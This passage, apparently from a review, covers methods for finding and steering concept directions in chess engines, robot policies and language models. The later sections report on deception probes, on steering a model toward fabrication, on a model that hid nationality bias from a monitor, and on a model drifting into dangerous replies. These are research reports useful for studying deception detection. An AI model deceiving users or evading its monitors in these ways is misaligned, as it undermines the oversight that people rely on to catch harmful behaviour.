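Solving a separate problem for each vector is slow, and a plan may combine several ideas. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to find many features at once in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder usually breaks down the activations for one input at a time. Poupart's version takes the activations for a starting position together with those for a later position from either a preferred or a rejected line.

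The features fall into two groups. Those in group c should describe what the two lines have in common, and those in group d should describe how they differ. Training therefore adds a penalty

Σ |cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻| + Σ |dⱼ⁺ dⱼ⁻|

where plus and minus again stand for the preferred and rejected lines. The first sum is zero when the c features have the same values in both lines. The second is zero when no d feature is active in both. A d feature with values of 0.8 and 0.5 adds 0.4 to the penalty, but one with values of 0.8 and 0 adds nothing.

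The autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which about 73 were active at a time, and it explained 81% of the variation in the activations. But the d features did not capture much of the difference between good and bad lines. A linear probe that used them to tell whether a position came from a good or bad line had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.57. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the c features, which were supposed to leave out this difference, scored 0.54.

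Some features acted as look-up tables. One was active on almost every square in positions from a particular line and inactive in an unrelated position. Another mostly responded to the corner square a1. Poupart also presents features that seem to represent piece safety and rook threats, but selected these examples by hand.

The labels may be part of the problem. Poupart generated the lines directly from the network's output, without a full search, and sampled the rejected moves from all moves except the network's first choice. Some of those moves may have been almost as good as the first choice, and Schut and colleagues removed such near-ties.

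### Plans in code and in words

Two studies from 2026 contrast or describe lines of play without looking inside a network. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why one move is better than another by writing a small program that should return "true" for positions that follow the better move and "false" for those that follow the weaker one. One such rule, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the two sets of positions but had little to do with why one side was ahead.

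To expose such rules, Press and Golubev also tested them on "nearby negatives". These positions come from lines that start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake, so the board still looks much like the successful ones. The rule failed on these positions because the pawn was still on d6. Schut and colleagues' method uses similar rejected lines that branch off late, but it uses them to help fit the concept vector, while Press and Golubev kept theirs for the test. A researcher could hold back some of the late-branching lines to check a concept vector in the same way.

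Each rule's score is its lowest accuracy on three groups of eight new positions: those after the better move, those after the weaker one, and the nearby negatives. When Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote rules directly for each pair of moves, the average score was 3.1%. It rose to 29.6% when the model first built a library of rules that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and the method then picked from it. Random guessing would average about 35%, because the score takes the worst of three results. The library helps, but most of its explanations are still unreliable. Press and Golubev also note that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

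Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had language models describe an engine's plan and measured how much the description improved another player's results. Unlike the grandmaster study, theirs included a baseline in which the player received no description. When the players were language models, a description of the engine's plan helped. A list of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", doesn't tell a player which moves carry them out, and it usually made little difference.

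Their players also had to play on against several of the opponent's replies, and the final score came from the line they handled worst. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study got credit for matching AlphaZero's move, which a player can find without seeing the plan behind it. Having them play on against different replies would better test whether they understood the plan.

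## Demonstrations and concept examples in robot policies

A demonstration of a robot arm putting a marker in a mug takes several seconds, and a concept such as "placing gently" appears only near the end. Someone looking for that concept in the arm's policy has to decide which moments count as examples. An expert judging a chess position doesn't have to make this choice, because the position stays the same. Unlike feature traces, ordinary demonstrations also aren't ordered from strong to weak.

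### Recordings that run out of step

Suppose the warehouse robot starts braking six seconds into one staged scene and nine seconds into another. At seven seconds it is braking in the first scene and still driving in the second, so averaging the activations at that time would mix two behaviours. The owner could line up the scenes at the start of braking, but later moments would still not match because some workers cross more slowly than others.

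*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings without matching them step by step. It takes the values of one sparse autoencoder feature at three moments in a run and keeps only their order. The values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 count as "lowest, highest, middle", and so do 1, 7 and 3. Three values can come in six orders, and the share of each order describes the run regardless of its length. The researchers pick the feature whose shares best separate successes from failures in 24 labelled runs per task. Steering that feature when a new run starts to resemble the failures raised success by about 10% relative to the unsteered policies, in simulation and on real robots. But a rise early in a run counts the same as a rise near the end, so the method would suit a concept like "hesitating" better than "slowing down before the crossing".

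The control device also affects every recording. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) had operators move an arm with a virtual reality headset's hand controller, completing each task in a single continuous motion. A policy may pause or try again, so if a researcher contrasted such demonstrations with the policy's own runs, a probe could separate them by smoothness alone. Recording both sets with the same device would remove much of this difference.

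Steering is harder to test as well, because each movement changes what the camera sees next. Steering that barely alters the first second of movement can leave the arm somewhere quite different ten seconds later. Researchers therefore need to run the whole task with the steering on.

### From images and an instruction to movements

Much of the recent work studies vision-language-action models, which build on networks already trained on images and text. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how π0.5 produces a movement. A backbone of about 3 billion parameters processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to produce a short sequence of motor commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps. In training it sees mixtures of noise x₀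 and a recorded action x₁,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change that leads from the noise to the action. Other models, such as OpenVLA, produce movements as tokens, in the way a language model produces words.

A researcher therefore has to choose whether to read activations from the backbone or the action expert and, in the action expert, at which refinement step. Many studies then average the activations over all tokens. Wulff and Cangelosi cite an investigation of five such models in which averaging destroyed information that the actions depended on.

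Their own experiments suggest that an instruction is a poor label for what a policy is doing. They changed the instructions given to π0.5 and a second model on recorded simulator runs. Swapping directions such as "left" and "right" strongly affected the predicted actions, but naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. A researcher might therefore label a run "reaching for the mug" because the instruction mentioned a mug, when the policy was following what it saw instead.

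### BaTCAVe: a score with an uncertainty

Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, adapted the TCAV score to robots. Their method, BaTCAVe, requires the user to define an action concept and an input concept. An action concept is a condition on the policy's output, such as "the arm moves right and down with the gripper open". An input concept is a set of examples, such as dark pictures, with a comparison set, such as light pictures.

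1. Instead of fitting a single direction v to one layer's activations, it estimates how plausible every direction is:

   p(v | labels) ∝ p(labels | v) × p(v)

The first factor on the right measures how well v separates the examples, and the second is a bell curve that favours small weights. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with a simpler one. It then draws many directions from this simpler distribution, computes each direction's TCAV score for the chosen action, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

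Sagar and colleagues advise trusting a score only when the directions classify new examples accurately and the standard deviation is small. If the accuracy is high but the standard deviation is large, the examples allow several explanations. Even a score that meets both conditions would be for the wrong concept if a confound ran through all the examples.

Their first test used a JetBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained its image network on 350 pictures from its camera, half of which showed an orange box as an obstacle. Many of the 20 engineering students they surveyed guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange, but BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score than orange. The researchers then varied the brightness of the box, and the network's confidence changed with it. This is the best evidence in the study because it tests the effect of brightness without relying on the concept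 direction.

The two scores are harder to compare because the darkness direction came from contrasting dark pictures with light ones, while the comparison pictures for orange had a random colour at every pixel. The orange direction may therefore partly represent the difference between a normal picture and static.

The next test used a simulated arm whose policy received sensor readings instead of pictures. Each "concept" was made by keeping one group of real readings and replacing the rest with random numbers. This can show which inputs matter, but such a concept is very different from an idea such as "giving way". For raising the gripper while lifting a cube, readings about the object scored 0.98 ± 0.10, the gripper's position scored 0.99 ± 0.04, and its orientation scored 0.42 ± 0.49.

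That last score means that about 42% of the sampled directions scored 1 and the rest scored 0, not that the influence was moderate. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.42 can have a standard deviation as high as √(0.42 × 0.58) = 0.49 only if every value is 0 or 1. All-or-nothing scores are expected here because the researchers tested the final linear layer. The examples didn't determine which way the direction should point.

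In a driving simulator, the concept "black shades", which stood for the road, scored 0 in the last image-processing layer and 0.82 in a later one. Sagar and colleagues conclude that the policy's errors don't originate in the image-processing part. But a score of 0 means only that steps towards "black" never raised the steering output, and those steps could have lowered it every time.

Like TCAV, BaTCAVe doesn't test whether steering a policy's activations would change the robot's behavior, or whether a high reading during ordinary driving means the concept is present.

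### Robotic Steering: choosing which parts to train

In Robotic Steering, Mitra and colleagues use demonstrations to decide which attention heads of a policy to train further. Despite its name, the method doesn't add anything to the activations. The backbones of π0.5 and its predecessor π0 each have 144 heads. An operator demonstrates a task 20 times, and the researchers score every head in three steps.

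1. Take the head's activations at one moment of one demonstration.
2. Find the k moments in the other demonstrations where the activations are most similar, with k between 10 and 40.
3. Average the operator's actions at those moments to predict the action at the original moment.

The score is the average squared error over all moments:

score = average of ‖predicted action − actual action‖²

As an invented example, suppose the operator lowers the gripper at 4 cm per second and k is 3. If the most similar moments for one head have speeds of 3, 4 and 5, the prediction is 4 and the error is zero. If those for another head have speeds of 4, −2 and 1, the prediction is 1 and the squared error is 9. The researchers keep the 20 heads with the lowest scores. The demonstrations can run at different paces, since a moment in a slow one can match any moment in a fast one.

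Training then adjusts the selected heads, along with the feed-forward layers and a few smaller modules. When Mitra and colleagues trained only the selected heads' queries, which determine what information a head picks out, the arm put the marker in the mug in 10% of trials. When they also trained the feed-forward layers, it succeeded in 80%.

The table compares the method with a standard one, LoRA, which trains small adjustments throughout the network. Both used the same 20 demonstrations, and each figure is the percentage of successes in 40 trials on a real arm.

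| Task | π0, standard | π0, selected heads | π0.5, standard | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put marker in mug | 75 | 80 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Press button hard | 45 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Pick up cube | 75 | 90 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Put cube in bowl | 60 | 85 | 65 | 80 |
| Push cup to bowl | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 27.5 |

Selecting heads gave better results in nine of the ten comparisons, with average gains of 16.5 percentage points for π0 and 7 for π0.5. It also required training 96% fewer parameters.

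It is less clear how much the choice of heads contributed, because the standard method also trains the image encoder and the action expert, which Robotic Steering mostly leaves unchanged. When Mitra and colleagues applied their own recipe to all 144 heads, success on the marker task was 45%, compared with 72.5% for the selected 20. Training fewer heads evidently helps, but they didn't train 20 random heads to see whether any small set would work. There is some indirect evidence that the choice matters, since success was only 15% with heads selected by another method, which adds noise to each head and keeps those where the noise does the most harm.

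The selected heads also depend on which demonstrations are used. Heads selected from different sets of demonstrations of the marker task overlapped by 54% to 82%, and those selected for the marker and bowl tasks overlapped by 74%. Two random sets of 20 heads would overlap by about 14%. The selection is clearly not random, but the heads chosen for "put the marker in the mug" can't be specific to mugs.

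The selected heads may not represent the task's meaning either. In 20 demonstrations of one task, the arm tends to move in similar ways from similar positions, so a head that only tracks the arm's position could predict the actions well. Scoring the joint angles the same way would show how much of this predictive success arm position explains. The demonstrations do show the task, and training on them improved the robot's behaviour, but the selection uses no comparison set, so it can't connect a head to a named concept.

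### Linear readouts that control a movement

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started with properties that sensors can measure, such as the gripper's position and the next commanded movement. The labels came with existing collections of robot recordings, one from a simulator and two from real arms, so there was little doubt that the examples matched their labels. They averaged the backbone's activations over all tokens and fitted linear probes in four models. The probes explained 81 to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position and 53 to 99% in its orientation.

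Some of these models receive the arm's sensor readings as input, so recovering the arm's position from their activations proves little. OpenVLA received a single image and no sensor readings, so its results are more informative. Commanded movements were harder to predict, and accuracy was about a third lower on real recordings than on simulated ones. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that real commands are noisier, and that policies trained on varied remote-control data link positions to actions less rigidly. How people recorded the demonstrations may therefore affect what a probe can find.

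Ordinary steering adds the same push every time. Their controller adds just enough to bring the probe's reading into a target range, and nothing if the reading is already there. If the reading r is below the minimum m, the push is

u = (m − r) w / ‖w‖²

Suppose the reading for a lift is 0.12 metres, the minimum is 0.20 and the weights are (3, 4). The push is 0.08 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.0096, 0.0128), which raises the reading by 3 × 0.0096 + 4 × 0.0128 = 0.08. This guarantees that the reading reaches the minimum, but not that the robot's movement does, so the researchers ran π0.5 with the controller switched on.

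They also tried behaviours that a sensor can't measure directly, such as which part of a mug the arm grasps. For the tests on the real arm, the researchers ran the unsteered policy 50 times on each task and fitted the probes to those runs rather than to staged examples. The runs contained both outcomes. The table gives the percentage of runs with the preferred behaviour. "Word neurons" is an earlier method that finds neurons associated with particular words and fixes their activations.

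| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Changed instruction | Word neurons | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp mug by its handle (real arm) | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose banana over metal fork (real arm) | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose glass bowl over plastic bowl (real arm) | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Moving the activations along the probe's direction clearly changed what the arm did. It is less certain that the directions represent "handle" or "banana". The handle probe had only seven positive examples, because the unsteered policy grasped the handle in just 14% of its 50 runs, and the mug may have stood at a convenient angle in those runs. If the banana usually lay on the left, the banana direction could mean "go left". Repeating the steered runs with the objects swapped would settle this.

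A random direction would also be a useful control. The unsteered policy chose the banana and the fork about equally often, so steering it in even an irrelevant direction might make it consistently choose one of them.

### COAST: contrasting successes with failures

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, also used the policy's own runs, but sorted them by whether the robot completed its task. In the simulated tests, the simulator detected success automatically. They collected activations from one layer of the action expert, using fifteen runs per task. For two of the three groups of simulated tasks, they used partially trained versions of π0.5, because the fully trained ones rarely failed.

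COAST doesn't compute a difference of means. It subtracts each group's average and then measures how much the activations vary along each direction. A direction with variance λ gets the weight

μ = λ / (λ + 1/a²)

where a is an adjustable setting. With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. If a direction has weight s in the successful runs and f in the failed ones, and the two groups vary along the same directions, the combined weight is

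1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

The weight is 0.82 when s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and 0.10 when s = f = 0.9. While the robot acts, COAST multiplies the activations along each direction by 1 − β + β × weight. With β = 0.1, this shrinks them by 2% along the first direction and 9% along the second. COAST therefore mostly preserves directions along which successful runs vary and failed runs don't.

COAST raised π0.5's average success rate from 43% to 80% on ten long simulated kitchen and household tasks, and from 57% to 82% on 26 simpler simulated ones. On a real arm, it raised success on three tasks by about 40 percentage points on average, with 15 trials per task. Miao and colleagues also tested random directions with the same set of weights, which lowered success on the 26 simpler tasks by 3 points. On those tasks, a version of COAST raised success by 22 points and an ordinary difference of means raised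 it by 10. The improvement therefore depends on which directions COAST preserves.

The exact figures need some caution. Several tables give the best result from a range of settings, although the paper describes choosing the settings on separate runs. All 30 success rates listed for COAST with π0.5 on the ten long tasks are multiples of 1/15, which would be very unlikely if each came from 30 runs, as stated. The paper also reports that COAST works when fitted on one task and applied to another, but some of those gains are impossible given the baselines elsewhere in the paper, such as a rise of 60 points from a baseline of 53%.

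Success is also an outcome rather than a concept. In successful runs, the object may have been within easy reach, or the gripper may have closed at the right moment. Failed runs may also include many moments after the mistake when the arm hovers in the wrong place. COAST can use any of these differences, and we can't tell from a better success rate which of them mattered.

### Named concepts and useful parts

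Before settling on their selection rule, Mitra and colleagues tried choosing the heads that best distinguished demonstrations of the target task from demonstrations of other tasks. The best 20 heads were 86.75% accurate, 20 random heads 82.5% and the worst 20 heads 81.25%. The researchers dropped this approach because information about the task was nearly everywhere. A probe could have found the concept "this is the marker task" in almost any head without showing which heads were worth training.

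A named concept is easier to check when the behaviour is visible in the policy's output. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied a navigation policy that sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a movement. They computed a steering direction as the difference of means between simulated cases where the policy reasoned and simulated cases where it acted directly. With a distorted camera image, the policy reasoned in only about 3% of cases. Steering with this direction raised the rate to 100%, while random directions never raised it above 3%. Because the reasoning is visible, there is little doubt that the direction controls whether the policy writes it out.

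The benefit to navigation is less certain. On a real robot, an operator switched on the steering only after the unsteered policy had failed. The policy succeeded on its own in 37% of trials, and with steering it succeeded in 59% of the remaining trials, for a total success rate of 74%. Makowski and colleagues don't report giving the unsteered policy a second chance, so some of the later successes may have come from trying again.

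The warehouse owner could make a similar mistake if she contrasted trouble-free deliveries with near misses. The resulting direction might prevent near misses by making the robot slower everywhere.

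## Language models told to act out a concept

The warehouse owner needed a crossing, an operator and several workers to stage 40 scenes of giving way. A researcher who studies a language model can stage thousands of examples of honesty or sarcasm by typing a sentence, because the model will act out almost anything people ask for. No other kind of staging takes as little effort. But a model that lies on request is also following an instruction, so a direction computed from such lies could represent either lying or following instructions.

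### Subtracting one prompt from another

The simplest recipe uses pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. A typical pair, mentioned in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, is "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings". The researcher runs both prompts through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and averages the results over n pairs:

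d = (1/n) Σ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

This is the difference of means again, with two sets of prompts matched pair by pair. The topic, most of the wording, and anything else the two prompts in a pair share largely cancel. Any differences between them stay in the direction, including the word "don't". That study avoided such pairs to keep quirks of the prompts out of its directions.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used different methods to find concepts and behaviours. For a concept such as happiness, they showed a model a passage followed by the words "The amount of happiness is" and read the activations at the last token. For a behaviour such as lying, which the model has to carry out before anyone can record it, they gave one instruction that called for the behaviour and another that didn't, and read the activations at each token of the reply.

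They looked for the direction along which the differences varied most, rather than averaging them. If every pair differed in the same way, the differences wouldn't vary. They therefore reversed every second difference, which makes a shared difference the largest source of variation. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* used almost the same examples of honesty to train a classifier. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) quote the prompts in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks for a deceptive person instead. The researcher supplies the same reply after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the", so any difference in the model's activations on the reply must come from the instruction. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each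 statement so that the probe can't just learn to recognise completed facts as true or false.

Zou and colleagues define an honest model as one that states what it believes, and a truthful model as one that avoids stating falsehoods. A model that repeats a common misconception it believes is therefore honest but not truthful.

### Directions for personas

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the recipe to 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A typical question is how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A second language model judged how fully the first played the role in each answer, and the researchers discarded the answers that fell short. They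 then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get the role's vector.

They then subtracted the average of all fully played roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. In each of the three models tested, it was similar to the direction along which the roles varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end of that direction, and ghosts and bards were at the other end.

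The axis also tracked changes that the model had not been prompted to make. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually gave dangerous replies. Limiting the activations to their usual range along the axis reduced such replies. Acted roles can therefore help find a direction that matters in unacted behaviour. But the axis is very broad, since it measures only how far a model is from its default character. This result is little evidence about whether the direction for a particular trait, such as "bitter", would also carry over to unacted behaviour.

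Finding a direction for a personality trait takes one system prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it. *PERSONA* (2026) had several language models write these prompts to test whether the choice of writer matters. The resulting directions all worked well for steering LLaMA-3-8B, even when the writer was a small open model. The directions therefore don't depend on one model's writing habits, although language models may share some habits.

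### How much depends on the wording

The performance of a deception probe depends heavily on what the prompts used to train it ask for. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts used as replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The result for Llama 3.3 70B was similar.

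They also wrote 23 pairs of instructions based on a psychological classification of deception, which includes white lies, bluffs and concealment. The standard honest and deceptive pair had an average AUROC of 0.69 on ten collections of deceptive and honest replies. Using the best of the 23 pairs for each collection raised this to 0.80. The largest gain was on a collection where the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. The standard pair scored 0.37 there, so it tended to rank lies as more honest than honest answers. A pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.70.

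Some of that gain is luck, because the researchers picked the best pair after seeing all 23 scores, and the highest score usually overstates how well a method works. A single pair chosen in advance, using separate examples, averaged 0.72. Probes trained directly on examples from each collection did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the labelled replies, but the acted examples mostly led to other directions. The probes trained on each collection may have relied on its confounds, so their scores don't prove that deception itself was easy to detect.

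### Acted and spontaneous deception

Luikham's experiments with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly compared acted and spontaneous deception. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. The acted prompts also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out, while the spontaneous prompts gave it a motive but no such instruction. The scenarios were still artificial, since another language model wrote them.

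The table gives the best results for probes that distinguish honest from deceptive answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on honest answers and its accuracy on deceptive ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | Acted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Acted | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Acted | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 0.92 |

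The 0.89 comes from a probe trained at the last token before the reply and tested on the reply itself, an unusual combination. Probes trained on acted replies did worse, and they also failed to tell fabrication from omission in spontaneous answers. Probes trained on spontaneous answers recognised 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions, so the distinction was detectable.

The directions are consistent with these results. The acted and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, measured over the tokens of the reply. For fabrication, the part of either direction that lies along the other accounts for 0.52² = 27% of its squared length. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of each direction is not shared.

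At the last token before the reply, the cosine similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases there was 53% accurate, little better than guessing, so there was hardly any readable sign that the model was about to deceive. In the acted cases, the prompt already contains an order to deceive, so a direction from that token may mostly represent the order.

Even so, directions from that token were the best ones for steering. A judge model scored the answers for deception from 0 to 100. These are the average scores on the spontaneous prompts:

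| | No steering | Acted direction subtracted | Acted direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

The acted direction was much better at producing fabrications, and the spontaneous one was slightly better at producing omissions. On prompts that ordered the model to fabricate, subtracting the acted direction lowered the score from 92.8 to 6.9, while subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it to 37.8. Overall, the acted directions steered better, even though probes trained on acted examples transferred less well.

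Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also separately examined the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. Subtracting the acted direction made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random ones. The first two percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but both are far above the average for random directions.

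Luikham suggests that acted deception may produce a stronger signal in the activations, so its direction has larger effects. Another possibility is that adding the acted direction works like an order to deceive, and subtracting it works like an order to be honest. An order to be honest could reduce deception whatever its cause, so the steering results don't show that spontaneous deception depends on the acted direction.

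One test would be to set each activation's component along the acted direction to a neutral value, instead of subtracting the same amount every time. If spontaneous deception barely moves the activations along that direction, this would change them little, and the model should keep deceiving.

### True and false answers from the same persona

When an instruction determines the label, a probe can score well just by recognising the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test that rules this out. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each persona answered roughly 100 yes-or-no questions, and the ordinary assistant answered the same ones. For example, the conspiracy theorist said the Moon landing took place on a film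 set, and the assistant said it was real. Three models answered all 1,486 questions both ways, which gave 8,916 responses.

They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. The flat-earther is therefore lying even though the answer fits the character. They chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

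They tested eight kinds of earlier probe in two ways. In the ordinary test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so every false answer came after a persona prompt and every true one after the assistant's prompt. In the shared-persona test, both answers followed the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt came before both the statement that the landing was real and the statement that it was staged, so the prompt no longer indicated whether an answer was true.

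The shared-persona test also disadvantages the true answer, which is out of character and unlikely under that prompt. The researchers made three more tests to find out what the probes were responding to. In these tests, truth always conflicts with one possible confound.

For likelihood, the model plays a quiz that rewards wrong answers. After 16 rounds, mostly with wrong answers, it is more likely to give another wrong answer than a correct one. For persona belief, the system prompt describes a character named Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. For compliance, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. If the question is "What is 7 + 6?", the true answer "(13)" breaks the rule and the false answer "[11]" follows it. Other examples require parentheses, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting one kind of bracket.

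The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. In all five tests, an AUROC of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Ordinary test | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Orders to be truthful or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
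| Role-plays with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

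The top row shows the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that learned from paired instructions. Its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.44 when both answers follow the same persona prompt. This isn't very surprising, because its training examples paired the same true statements with both instructions. It learned to tell the instructions apart and didn't have to tell true statements from false ones.

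Its score of 0.17 for compliance means it ranked the obedient false answer as more honest in about 83% of comparisons. The training data may also explain this result. A true statement obeys an order to be honest and disobeys an order to be deceptive, so honesty and obedience were correlated. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the cause may be more general, because companies train language models to be honest and a dishonest answer already goes against that training.

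All but one of the earlier probes in the table scored below 0.5 on compliance. The exception, which came from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", ranked answers the wrong way round in the ordinary test, with an AUROC of 0.20.

But compliance can't be the whole explanation. The probe that learned from repeated and contradicted information scored 0.03 on the compliance test but 0.90 on the shared-persona test, where the true answer also goes against the system prompt. Using the wrong brackets and stepping out of character may be too different for one to serve as a test of the other.

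The score of the probe trained on orders to be truthful or untruthful is also hard to explain. This probe had nearly the same training examples as the one in the top row, yet it scored 0.82 in the shared-persona test. The two probes differed in one word of the instruction, in how the researchers computed the direction, and in which layer they used. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

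### Training truth against obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own linear probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, plus examples in which the system prompt requires a wrong answer. In one, the prompt says to answer every question with "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The obedient answer is also far more likely, so the honest answer in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely. Combined with the ordinary statements, these examples work much like the warehouse owner's crossed design.

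The new probe scored 0.98 in both persona tests. It also scored at least 0.90 on the two Gemma models in the study, where the earlier probes often failed more severely than on Llama. It did worst on the fictional personas, and its lowest score on Llama was 0.89, for the wizard.

As the researchers acknowledge, its perfect scores on the other three tests are less impressive because they had identified those confounds before building the training data. The shared-persona test is somewhat more independent, since its personas never appear in the training data, but it also sets truth against likelihood and compliance.

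There is also evidence of at least one unidentified confound. On Gemma 4, the probe based on the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.17 in the shared-persona test. Something other than the three tested confounds must have caused the low score, and it could also affect the new probe in some other setting.

The new probe seems to detect statements that contradict what the assistant would normally say. This is useful, but such statements aren't always deceptive. A flat-earther persona, for example, may not be trying to fool anybody. The probe may also miss a careful deceiver who misleads people using only true statements.

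### Reflex, role-play and changed belief

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why an apparent example may not qualify.

Apparent deception may be a reflex. A scale borrowed from research on animals puts a stick insect's camouflage at the bottom and a poker player's bluff at the top. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, is somewhere in between. It may understand what its owner will believe, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Changing the owner's beliefs would help distinguish the two. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

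Language models raise the same difficulty. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The monitor failed to detect this, but the behaviour could have come from either a plan to hide information or a habit of writing unkindly about some applicants.

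The model may also be playing a part. In *MASK*, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to report to the President after a security incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made for prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues caution that a model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until asked.

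Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and Gemini was very hard to talk out of this claim. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are" Qwen, Gemini dropped the claim when asked to stop role-playing. If the plain version changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, though it would be a lie under von Klinski and colleagues' definition.

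The role-play problem affects acted deception most directly, because the researcher has openly asked for a performance. A probe that perfectly recognises acted deception may therefore be detecting the acting. Luikham's results suggest that it detects more than acting, since the directions for acted and spontaneous deception overlap. But a model that deceives spontaneously in an invented scenario may also be playing a part.

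### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties and find all of them useful but incomplete.

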